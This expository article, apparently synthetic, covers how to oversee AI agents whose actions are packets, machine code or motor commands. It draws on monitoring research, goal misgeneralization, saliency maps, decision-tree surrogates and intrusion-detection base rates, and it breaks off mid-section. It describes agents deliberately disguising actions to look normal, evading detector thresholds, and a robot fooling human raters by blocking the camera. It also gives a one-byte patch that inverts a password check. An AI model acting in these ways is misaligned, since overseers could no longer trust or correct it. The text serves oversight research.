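# Overseeing agents whose actions are not human-readable commands

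## Agents that act through packets, machine code and control signals

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, usually without a person approving each step. Many agents type commands, call software tools and write messages, and anyone who knows the tools can read the record afterwards. Others set the rate at which a computer sends packets (the small units into which networks divide data), write the bytes that a processor executes, or turn the joints of a robot. Even a complete log of such actions can leave a competent reader with no idea what the agent was doing or why. This is a problem for the agent's overseer, the person or system responsible for judging its behaviour and intervening.

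### A running example

LunarLander, a small simulation of a spacecraft landing on the moon, has all the basic parts: an observation, an action and a reward. The *Lunar Lander* documentation for Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments for learning agents, gives the rules. At every step the agent receives an observation made up of eight numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and for each leg a 1 if it touches the ground or a 0 if it doesn't. The agent then chooses one of four actions, coded 0 to 3: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. The reward is a single number that rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100, and a crash subtracts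 100. A total of 200 points counts as a solution.

An agent's policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Reinforcement learning (RL) builds the policy by trial and error. The training program runs many attempts and adjusts the network to increase the reward. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps, after which it averaged about 230 points over 30 attempts. A trajectory is the ordered record of the observations, actions and rewards in one attempt.

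Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, who train robots at the company Physical Intelligence, write the probability of a whole trajectory τ as a product:

$$P(\tau) = p(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, π is the agent's policy, and $p$ describes how the world responds, including the effects of gravity, wind and the engines. The formula assumes that each observation contains everything relevant about the current state, a simplification that Amin and colleagues acknowledge. The log records only the combined result of π and $p$, so an overseer who watches a descent go wrong must still work out which of them caused the failure.

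### Why a complete log can be unreadable

A text agent gives its overseer much more to go on because people can read its commands. If it runs a command that deletes a folder named "backups", even a person new to the agent can tell what happened and roughly how serious the consequences are. Many text agents also write out their reasoning before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, warns that some misbehaviour can go undetected even when the reasoning is monitored, and AISI's own tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

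*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which reading an agent's reasoning can fail. The text may omit the information, it may present the information in a form that nobody can easily understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still misjudge it. Reading an agent's actions can fail in the same three ways. A lander's trajectory is an example of the second, because it contains plenty of information that nobody can easily understand. An action is legible if a competent person can tell its meaning and likely effect from the record of it.

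Speed is one obstacle. Amin and colleagues' experimental robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, and the policy sends each joint and gripper a new command 50 times a second. That is seven numbers every 20 milliseconds for one arm, or 1.26 million an hour. A person reading one number a second without a break would need two weeks to read an hour of one arm's commands. Amin and colleagues had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

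Slow playback would deal with speed but not with the number of dimensions. The robot model in *Rho* (2026) allows up to 32 numbers in each action. Sage, a learned program that decides how fast to send data over a congested network, takes in 69 numbers at a time, and those numbers constrain one another. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) gives the example of a high delivery rate together with heavy packet loss on an uncongested link, which no real network queue can produce. A reader who checked each number separately against its normal range could miss this combination.

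The numbers also mean little outside their context. Depending on how the engineers set up the robot, the same slot in one of *Rho*'s action vectors can hold a joint angle or a hand movement, given as either a target position or a change from the current one. Context matters even for the lander. Firing the main engine slows the craft if it is upright but drives it into the ground if it is overturned. The rotation reading is, according to Gymnasium, in units of 0.4 radians per second, which nobody could guess from the log.

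The effects of an action can also be delayed. A sending rate chosen now changes the queues and losses that the controller will observe later, and therefore its later choices. A short burst from a side engine may be harmless in itself but start a tilt that ends in a crash a hundred steps later, in which case no single row of the log contains the mistake.

A policy translated into a simpler form can still be too large for a person to follow. *SIA* (2026) reports that Metis, an earlier tool for explaining network controllers, turns them into decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes.

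### Where these agents work

Network controllers decide how fast to send data, what quality of video to request or which server gets the next job. Aurora, for example, converts a history of delays, throughput and losses into changes of sending rate (*CCLab*, 2026). Researchers have also applied RL to other networking tasks, including routing, caching and security (*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, 2025). Cyber-defence agents protect a network against an intruder. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) use CAGE 2, a popular simulation in which the defender protects 13 computers. At each step it receives 52 bits and picks one of 145 actions, such as restoring a machine or placing a decoy. These actions have readable names, but the log doesn't record why the agent chose a particular machine at a particular moment. Sometimes the log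 also misses an intrusion. Bates and colleagues point out that an intruder can take over a machine and lose it again within one step, leaving no trace in the observation at the end of that step.

Agents that work in machine code either build a routine one processor instruction at a time or edit an existing program. They might be rewarded for the speed of the finished program, provided it still passes its tests. Every byte has an exact published meaning, but that meaning depends on where the processor starts reading. On the x86 processors found in many laptops and servers, the five bytes B8 74 05 00 00 load the number 1,396 into one of the processor's registers. If the processor starts one byte later, it reads 74 05 as an instruction to skip five bytes ahead if the last comparison found two values equal. If the 74 is changed to 75, the skip happens when the values differ, so altering one byte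 can make a password check accept wrong passwords and reject the right one. Software can convert bytes back into named instructions, but the reader must still work out the purpose of what may be thousands of them.

Some agents control robot arms, vehicles or aircraft. Many of the newer ones are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot or vehicle actions. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) adds the robot's joint positions, speeds and gripper force to these inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe two main ways of encoding the output. Some models divide each movement into numbered bins and predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word, while others generate the continuous values directly. Many output several future commands at once. Amin and colleagues trained a model that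 also writes its next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", though less often than it issues commands. Such text does not necessarily explain the motion that follows.

Most research on reading and testing policies, however, uses agents that play games. Failures do no harm, and the researcher knows the reward exactly and can rerun the same position with one detail changed. Individual moves are often easy to read (any chess player can read "knight to f3"), but the plan behind them is hard to work out.

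### Four failures to catch

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things an overseer may need to detect. For agents whose actions are numerical, sorting failures by cause is more useful, because failures with different causes can produce similar logs but need different remedies.

One cause is a changed environment. The policy stays the same, but the conditions are now out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ from those in which it was trained. Gymnasium lets the user alter LunarLander's gravity and add wind. Mittag and colleagues also jammed an engine, so that it kept repeating one action while the policy issued others. The action column of the trajectory then recorded the policy's commands rather than what the engines did. In another test, they replaced observations with ones up to ten steps old. Each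 of these looks ordinary but arrives late.

Incompetence, by contrast, means doing badly where doing well was possible. Hè and colleagues found that, on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage cut its sending rate sharply after losses and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, an established controller that does not depend on a learned policy. BBR's result shows that better performance was possible on that link, so the shortfall was Sage's fault. In an outage where every controller fails, poor results would not be evidence against any of them.

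An agent may also competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Their formal test for this failure requires that the reward is low and that the pursuit of some goal explains the agent's trajectories better than an unoptimised mechanism does. The test does not identify the goal. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun recordings, and it took further experiments to favour the former. LunarLander is similarly ambiguous. The pad is always at the same coordinates, so ordinary landings cannot show whether a policy has learned to seek the pad or that location. Langosco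 and colleagues think this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can still use its skill to reach bad outcomes.

The last case is deliberate disguise, in which an agent chooses actions that will look normal to the overseer. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system competently pursuing a misaligned goal may have reason to deceive its operators. Their argument is about more advanced systems, and their game-playing agents did not demonstrate such deception. The case is included here because many monitoring methods assume that bad behaviour will look different from good, and disguise undermines that assumption.

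These causes can combine. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal did no visible harm until the environment changed, and Sage's weakness did not show on ordinary traffic.

### Where an overseer can act, and how detectors err

An overseer can examine an agent's recorded behaviour, internal activity and stated reasoning, and can intervene before its actions take effect. Recorded behaviour, such as trajectories, video or packet logs, is available for nearly every agent. Internal activity is the set of numbers inside the policy's neural network while it computes an action, which a developer with access to the neural network can inspect. Stated reasoning exists only where the agent produces words, so the LunarLander policy has none. A separate component can intervene by blocking or replacing a command before it reaches the engine or the computer network. Developers of text agents already combine several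 of these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, then uses AI reviewers and investigators, and ends with a human response.

Much of this work depends on detectors, which are programs that score each step or trajectory, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. A detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but generally causes more false alarms. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 ordinary LunarLander runs and set most of the detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of the scores from ordinary behaviour.

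The number of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one case. Suppose an overseer scores every command to the robot arm and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless commands exceed it. At 50 commands a second, that makes 1,800 false alarms an hour. The share of alarms worth answering also depends on the base rate, which is how common the harmful case is among everything the detector examines. A detection rate holds only for the kind of failure tested. A detector that catches nine jammed engines out of ten may catch far fewer agents that choose their actions to keep the score below the threshold.

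## What people can judge from recordings and explanations

Almost anyone can watch a video of a robot and judge whether it did the job, even though few people could follow its motor commands. Researchers have used such judgements to train agents and to check them. The judgements can fail when the video doesn't show something relevant, or when it is consistent with more than one goal the agent might have. Several tools are meant to help by picking out the moments worth watching, marking the parts of an image that influenced an action, or copying the policy into readable rules.

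### Judging short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the task's own reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict a reward for every step so that the preferred clips had higher totals. The policy learned from the predicted rewards by reinforcement learning while people kept comparing new clips.

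A formula turns the comparisons into rewards. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1, written $\sigma^1$, to clip 2:

$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward for an observation and action. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%, that the person chooses the first clip. If they do, the penalty on the reward model is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If they choose the second, the penalty is 1.31 and training changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability of either choice is never more than 95%.

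The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by RL on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons learned substantially in most games but often fell short of ordinary RL. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People saw less than 1% of what the agents did in training. The same technique later became a standard part of training chat assistants, where people compare written answers instead of clips.

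The clips also left out relevant information. The original robot tasks penalised large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching the video can't see torque. An overseer with only the video might therefore approve a smooth movement that was straining the motors. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In a test with a simulated rater, when the comparisons came only from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had not been trained on feedback about behaviour that the policy developed later.

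OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the best-known failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People approved of what they saw, the reward model learned what they approved of, and RL found an easy way to produce it. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Once somebody had noticed the problem, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem. A numerical record of the object's position could also have exposed it, since an object the robot hasn't grasped doesn't move with the hand.

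### Recordings that fit two goals

In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, viewers couldn't have worked out the agent's goal from accurate video of the training levels. The coin was at the far end of each training level, next to a wall. It was the only source of reward, and reaching it ended the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved identically to one whose goal was to get to the end.

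More recordings of training levels would not have helped, and the reason is mathematical. After an observer sees a trajectory τ, the observer's belief that the agent is pursuing goal $R$ should follow this rule:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The term $\eta(R)$ is the observer's belief that the agent has goal $R$ before seeing any recordings, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce trajectory $\tau$. If "get the coin" and "reach the end" make every training trajectory equally likely, the recordings multiply the observer's belief in each goal by the same number. No matter how many training recordings they watch, the ratio between the two beliefs changes only when they see a level where the coin and the end are in different places.

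Even when a test moves the coin, the success rate alone can mislead an overseer. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels, and the resulting agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

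Researchers had to design experiments to find out what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This ruled out "move to the wall" as a description of the policy. The critic, a part of the training system that estimates future reward, had instead learned to give the highest values to positions beside the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, a preference for colour over shape that nobody could have predicted from the training runs.

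Varying the training levels greatly reduced the failure, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the CoinRun result, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze where Langosco and colleagues moved a piece of cheese around within one corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. *CoinRun* instead let an agent continue learning on the test levels without any reward information, after which it would turn back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. All of these remedies rely on someone including levels in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behavior. This is easy in a game with one coin, but the designer of a robot or network controller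 may not know which coincidences its training data contains.

### Choosing the moments to show

An overseer who can't watch everything might watch the moments that matter most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote an algorithm that finds them. It uses the agent's Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

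$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When a lander is high above the pad, its best action might be worth 195 points and its worst 190, so the importance is 5. Just above the ground, firing the main engine might be worth 180 points and doing nothing −60, so the importance is 240.

The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and scores the importance of each state as it occurs. It keeps the five most important moments, dropping the least important when a more important one appears. Each moment becomes a clip of 40 consecutive states, ten of them after the important one, and a minimum gap between clips prevents overlap. A person watches 200 states instead of 50 whole games. Because the five most important moments may all look alike, a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

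Amir and Amir showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents that differed in skill and asked them to choose one to play on their behalf. Participants were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching clips chosen by the algorithm than after watching random clips or the first clips of play. They also rated the algorithm's clips as more helpful. Their choices improved further when the algorithm avoided similar moments.

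These results are about judging skill. Finding a wrong goal is harder, because the algorithm uses the agent's own Q-values to pick the important moments. If those values were as unaffected by the coin as the CoinRun critic's were, nothing about the coin would make the algorithm select the moment when the agent runs past it. An overseer who had a separate estimate of value could partly avoid this by using it to rank moments. Such summaries are also limited for comparing agents. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) reported this problem and instead built summaries around the disagreements between two policies, which may be more useful to an overseer checking an update to an existing controller.

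### What a saliency map supports

A summary shows what the agent did but not which features of the scene led to it. Saliency maps are meant to show this by colouring the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur one small patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. The map shows only how pixels affect the output, but people tend to interpret it as a story about objects and plans, such as "the agent is watching the enemy so that it can get away".

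Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers had checked these stories. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

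They then tested three explanations, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects around. One was the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up through it, and the saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the claim were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together didn't preserve the pattern either. The highlight depended heavily on where objects were on the screen, which no one could have seen from the original map.

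In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent on the saliency map as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency maps barely changed, so someone looking at them could not have told which changes did more harm. Another explanation was that the agent paid more attention to enemies as they approached. This seemed obvious from watching the maps, but the researchers found no such relationship across 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

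The tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show that saliency maps are always misleading. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which experiments must then test. Later research has often examined the network's internal activity directly, using linear probes to detect concepts and causal interventions to check whether those concepts affect the agent's behaviour.

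### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A surrogate model replaces the policy with something a person can read, such as a decision tree. In a tree for LunarLander, one node might test whether the craft is falling faster than a certain speed, and the "yes" branch might end in "fire the main engine". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for training such trees.

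VIPER first runs the original policy, the teacher, and records the states it visits and the actions it chooses. It trains a decision tree on these examples. Then it runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to states that the teacher would have avoided. The teacher supplies the correct action for each of these states, and VIPER adds the new examples to the old ones and trains another tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

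Some mistakes cost more than others, so VIPER picks its training examples with weights. As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, explains, the weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the teacher can expect from that state. For a teacher that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips. A tree trained this way spends its limited number of branches on states where a wrong action would be expensive.

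The simplest measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy π:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s_i) = \pi(s_i)]$$

The symbol $\hat{\pi}$ stands for the tree, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. $F$ can be high even when the tree makes serious errors. Suppose a tree matches a LunarLander policy in 9,900 of 10,000 recorded states, for a fidelity of 99%. If the lander was tilting dangerously in only 120 of the 10,000 states, and all 100 mismatches are among those 120, the tree matches the policy in 17% of the dangerous states. An overseer who used the tree to predict how the policy recovers from a dangerous tilt would usually be wrong. Errors also add up over time. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, the tree has only about a 5% chance of getting through a 300-step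 landing without one.

Some mismatches, though, don't reduce the reward, because two actions can be equally good. VIPER's loss measures how much expected reward the tree's action gives up, according to the teacher network. Averaged over the states that the tree visits and multiplied by the number of steps, this loss equals the total reward that the tree gives up compared with the teacher. This is the right measure for someone who plans to run the tree in place of the network. Someone who wants to understand the network needs to know whether the two choose the same actions in the states the network will meet, including rare ones. A tree could land just as safely as the network by a different method, and it would then be a poor explanation of what the network does.

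*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the copies perform poorly when a tree is a bad fit for the original policy. More branches can improve the fit, but they also make the tree harder to read, as with Metis's trees for network controllers, which have thousands of nodes. VIPER produces much smaller trees than the method it built on, though *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they still don't offer the best performance for their size.

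### Six meanings of "auditable"

When people call an agent auditable, they may mean any of several properties, including fidelity. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) separates six of them and tests each one. The main experiments used CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, scoring up to 500 points. Liu trained eight networks the same way from different random starting points.

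To describe them, Liu divided each of the four numbers in an observation into four ranges, which gives 256 cells. Each rule gives the direction to push in one cell. A network's rule list includes a rule if, during training, the network pushed in that direction at least eight times in that cell and on at least 70% of its visits there.

| Property | What it asks | Result on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
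| Trace integrity | Is the log unaltered, and does replaying it give the same events? | Every check passed |
| Lossless coding | Can software restore the compressed log exactly? | Yes, but the file was 8.4% larger than with an ordinary compression program |
| Rule coverage | How much of the agent's behaviour in new runs do its rules address? | 48% of steps on average |
| Behavioural agreement | Do two networks choose the same action in new states? | 51.38% of the time, for the pair tested |
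| Composition quality | Do the combined rules make a good policy? | 206 points, against 500 for the best single networks |
| Value-model reliability | Are estimates of future reward good enough for combining policies? | No: the policy that relied on them scored 9 points |

The checking program can prove that a record matches what ran in the simulator. When Liu altered one reward in a copy of a 100,000-step record, the program rejected the copy at the first step. But even with a record this good, the check can't explain the network's choices or prove that whoever made the record was honest.

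The rule lists were more misleading. An overseer who compared only the lists of two of the networks would have concluded that the networks behaved much alike, because the lists had 77 cells in common and the rules agreed in every one. But in 10,000 new states the two networks chose the same action only 51.38% of the time. Predicting each network's more common action would have been right 51.32% of the time. One reason is that each network pushed almost exclusively in one direction in the states that the other tended to visit. Liu also suspects that the cells are too coarse, so two networks can share a rule for a cell but act differently in many of the states inside it. The low coverage probably contributed too, since about half of an average network's steps fell outside its rules.

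Rules can also describe the wrong version of a policy. Liu combined the rule lists of eight agents on Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and the lowest possible score is −500. Following the rule with the highest confidence scored −443, worse than the −187 from picking at random among the applicable rules. The rules came from training, when the agents chose actions partly at random to explore, whereas the finished agents always took their top choice. After Liu rebuilt the rules from those top choices, following the most confident rule scored −142 and beat random picking. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one way of dividing up the states, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger agents, but each property still needs to be tested separately.

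### Watching how a cyber agent learns

Surrogates and saliency maps usually explain a trained policy. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead follows a policy during training. Its agents learn to attack computer networks of 12 to 500 machines in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator. An agent starts with control of one machine and earns points for taking over others. Its actions include connecting to a service and searching for stored passwords.

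The framework divides each attack into an early phase, before the agent controls half the network, and a late phase, after it does. It also tracks several quantities inside the learning process, including the agent's estimated value for every action, the size of its prediction errors, and its entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. An entropy near zero means the policy nearly always picks the same action.

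On the largest network, one agent's entropy collapsed between training episodes 19 and 25, but its rewards fell only afterwards, so a developer watching only the reward would have noticed the problem later. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's most common action was always an attempt to connect to a Git service, which stores program code. In another test, the researchers disabled the attacker's most successful action partway through training. Prediction errors rose about sevenfold while the reward dipped only slightly, so the reward chart gave little sign of how much the agent had to relearn.

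The framework is useful for spotting that learning has gone wrong, but less useful for explaining why a trained agent attacks one machine rather than another. It needs access to the training process, which an outside overseer may not have. Goel and colleagues rate its diagnostic value as high and that of two common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, as low, but they chose the criteria themselves. They haven't yet tested whether it helps security analysts or developers make better decisions.

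### Whether the aids help people

Later experiments with Pac-Man agents supported the idea behind HIGHLIGHTS. Participants who saw important moments understood the agents significantly better than those who saw typical ones. Adding saliency maps, which are meant to show where the agent's attention is focused, had no such consistent benefit, so the choice of moments seems to have mattered more.

Readable rules can be hard to check. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge formal specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification is a set of precise constraints on behaviour, such as always staying a certain distance from an opponent. Participants had to decide whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. They were right 45% of the time on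 average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants.

People tended to accept the specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on faulty ones, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. A reviewer's feeling that they understand a set of rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are safe.

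The game was artificial and the participants were not responsible for a real system, so trained reviewers with more time might do better. But the study tested human readers, which newer technical work often does not. Liu's experiments involved none, and Liu explicitly makes no claim that the extracted rules are human-readable explanations of a network. A test of whether the rules help an overseer would have to include faulty policies and compare how many of them people catch with and without the rules.

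## What network anomaly detection shows about false alarms

Nobody can review everything an agent does, so an overseer needs an automatic way to pick out the cases that deserve a person's attention. Computer security teams have been building tools for this for more than forty years. They watch network traffic that they mostly can't read, because there is too much of it and encryption hides much of the content. Their tools catch some attacks but raise so many false alarms that analysts can easily miss the real attacks.

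### From packets to alarms

Monitoring software first groups packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that two programs exchange over a limited time. The software recognises it by the two computers' addresses, the ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and the protocol. It then reduces each flow to a row of features that describe its endpoints, timing and volume. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) gives packet counts, the gaps between packets and the distribution of bytes as examples. A model scores each row, and high-scoring flows become alerts for a security operations centre, the team that investigates them.

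An anomaly detector models normal traffic and scores each flow by how far it departs from that model. For example, an office computer might send an average of 40 megabytes to a backup server each night, with a standard deviation of 10. If it sent 90 megabytes one night, five standard deviations above the average, a simple detector would raise an alarm. Most real detectors combine many features, but they also measure how far traffic departs from normal.

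Signature detection instead compares traffic with stored descriptions of known attacks. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) describe signature detection as reacting to known attack patterns and anomaly detection as reacting to unknown deviations from the norm. Signatures are of little use against an attack that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection doesn't need a description, which makes it attractive for overseeing agents, because nobody can list every way a learned policy might fail.

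### Why most alarms are false

Take a network with 10 million harmless flows and 100 harmful ones a day. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful flows and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flow is harmful ($H$) once it has raised an alarm ($A$):

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

The base rate $P(H)$ is about 0.00001, so the result is about 0.0009. Counting flows gives the same answer. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms are real. The number of flows in this example is realistic, since *Ruling the Unruly* uses data from a commercial operations centre that monitors between 1 and 10 million connections a day.

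Catching every harmful flow would hardly help, since it would add only ten true alarms. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90% |

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of harmful flows at every false-alarm rate. In practice, a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more of them. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector is useful either, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of these flows correctly.

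In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small office whose computers produced a million log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a lower rate. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time, all from a single study, had rates at least ten times too high.

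Axelsson also expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Some experimental evidence supports this. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a study by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated alarms, 32% of which were real. Some had trained on sets with 52% real alarms, and others on sets with only 12%. The first group caught more real threats in the test and made fewer false accusations.

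### Unusual traffic and harmful traffic

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite the many that researchers had published. One reason they gave was that ordinary traffic varies enormously. People install new applications, connect new devices and work irregular hours, and no two networks are alike, so a detector has no stable pattern of normal traffic to learn. Errors also do more harm than they do when an online shop recommends the wrong book, because a missed intrusion can be disastrous and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Goldschmidt and Chudá find that most of these problems persist.

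Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap": the detector reports that a flow is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful. The 90 megabytes in the backup example could be a thief's copy of the company's files or an employee's holiday video. The anomaly score would be the same either way, and measuring the volume more precisely would not distinguish them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts reaching a real operations centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, according to a summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026). Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or between two and thirteen a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. More accurate matching would not have removed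 that 49%, because the detection rules had worked as written.

The number of false alarms also depends on what an organisation counts as harm. The centre in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) records an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, so an alert about a real attack that failed is usually not a true positive. One of the centre's clients, a large educational institution, accounted for more than 28 million alerts. Researchers are studying whether language models can help sort alerts, for example in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

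### Detectors at a workable alarm rate

More elaborate models have not reliably solved the problem. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) compared five graph-based detectors with GIDS-Lite, a deliberately simple detector they built without a neural network. The five detectors treat a network as a graph, with computers as points and their connections as lines. GIDS-Lite describes each connection with 296 numbers, which cover the two computers and their history of contact. It compresses these to 12 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. Zhao and Hassan fitted the compression to the earliest traffic, so GIDS-Lite reconstructs similar connections accurately, and a large error marks a connection as unusual.

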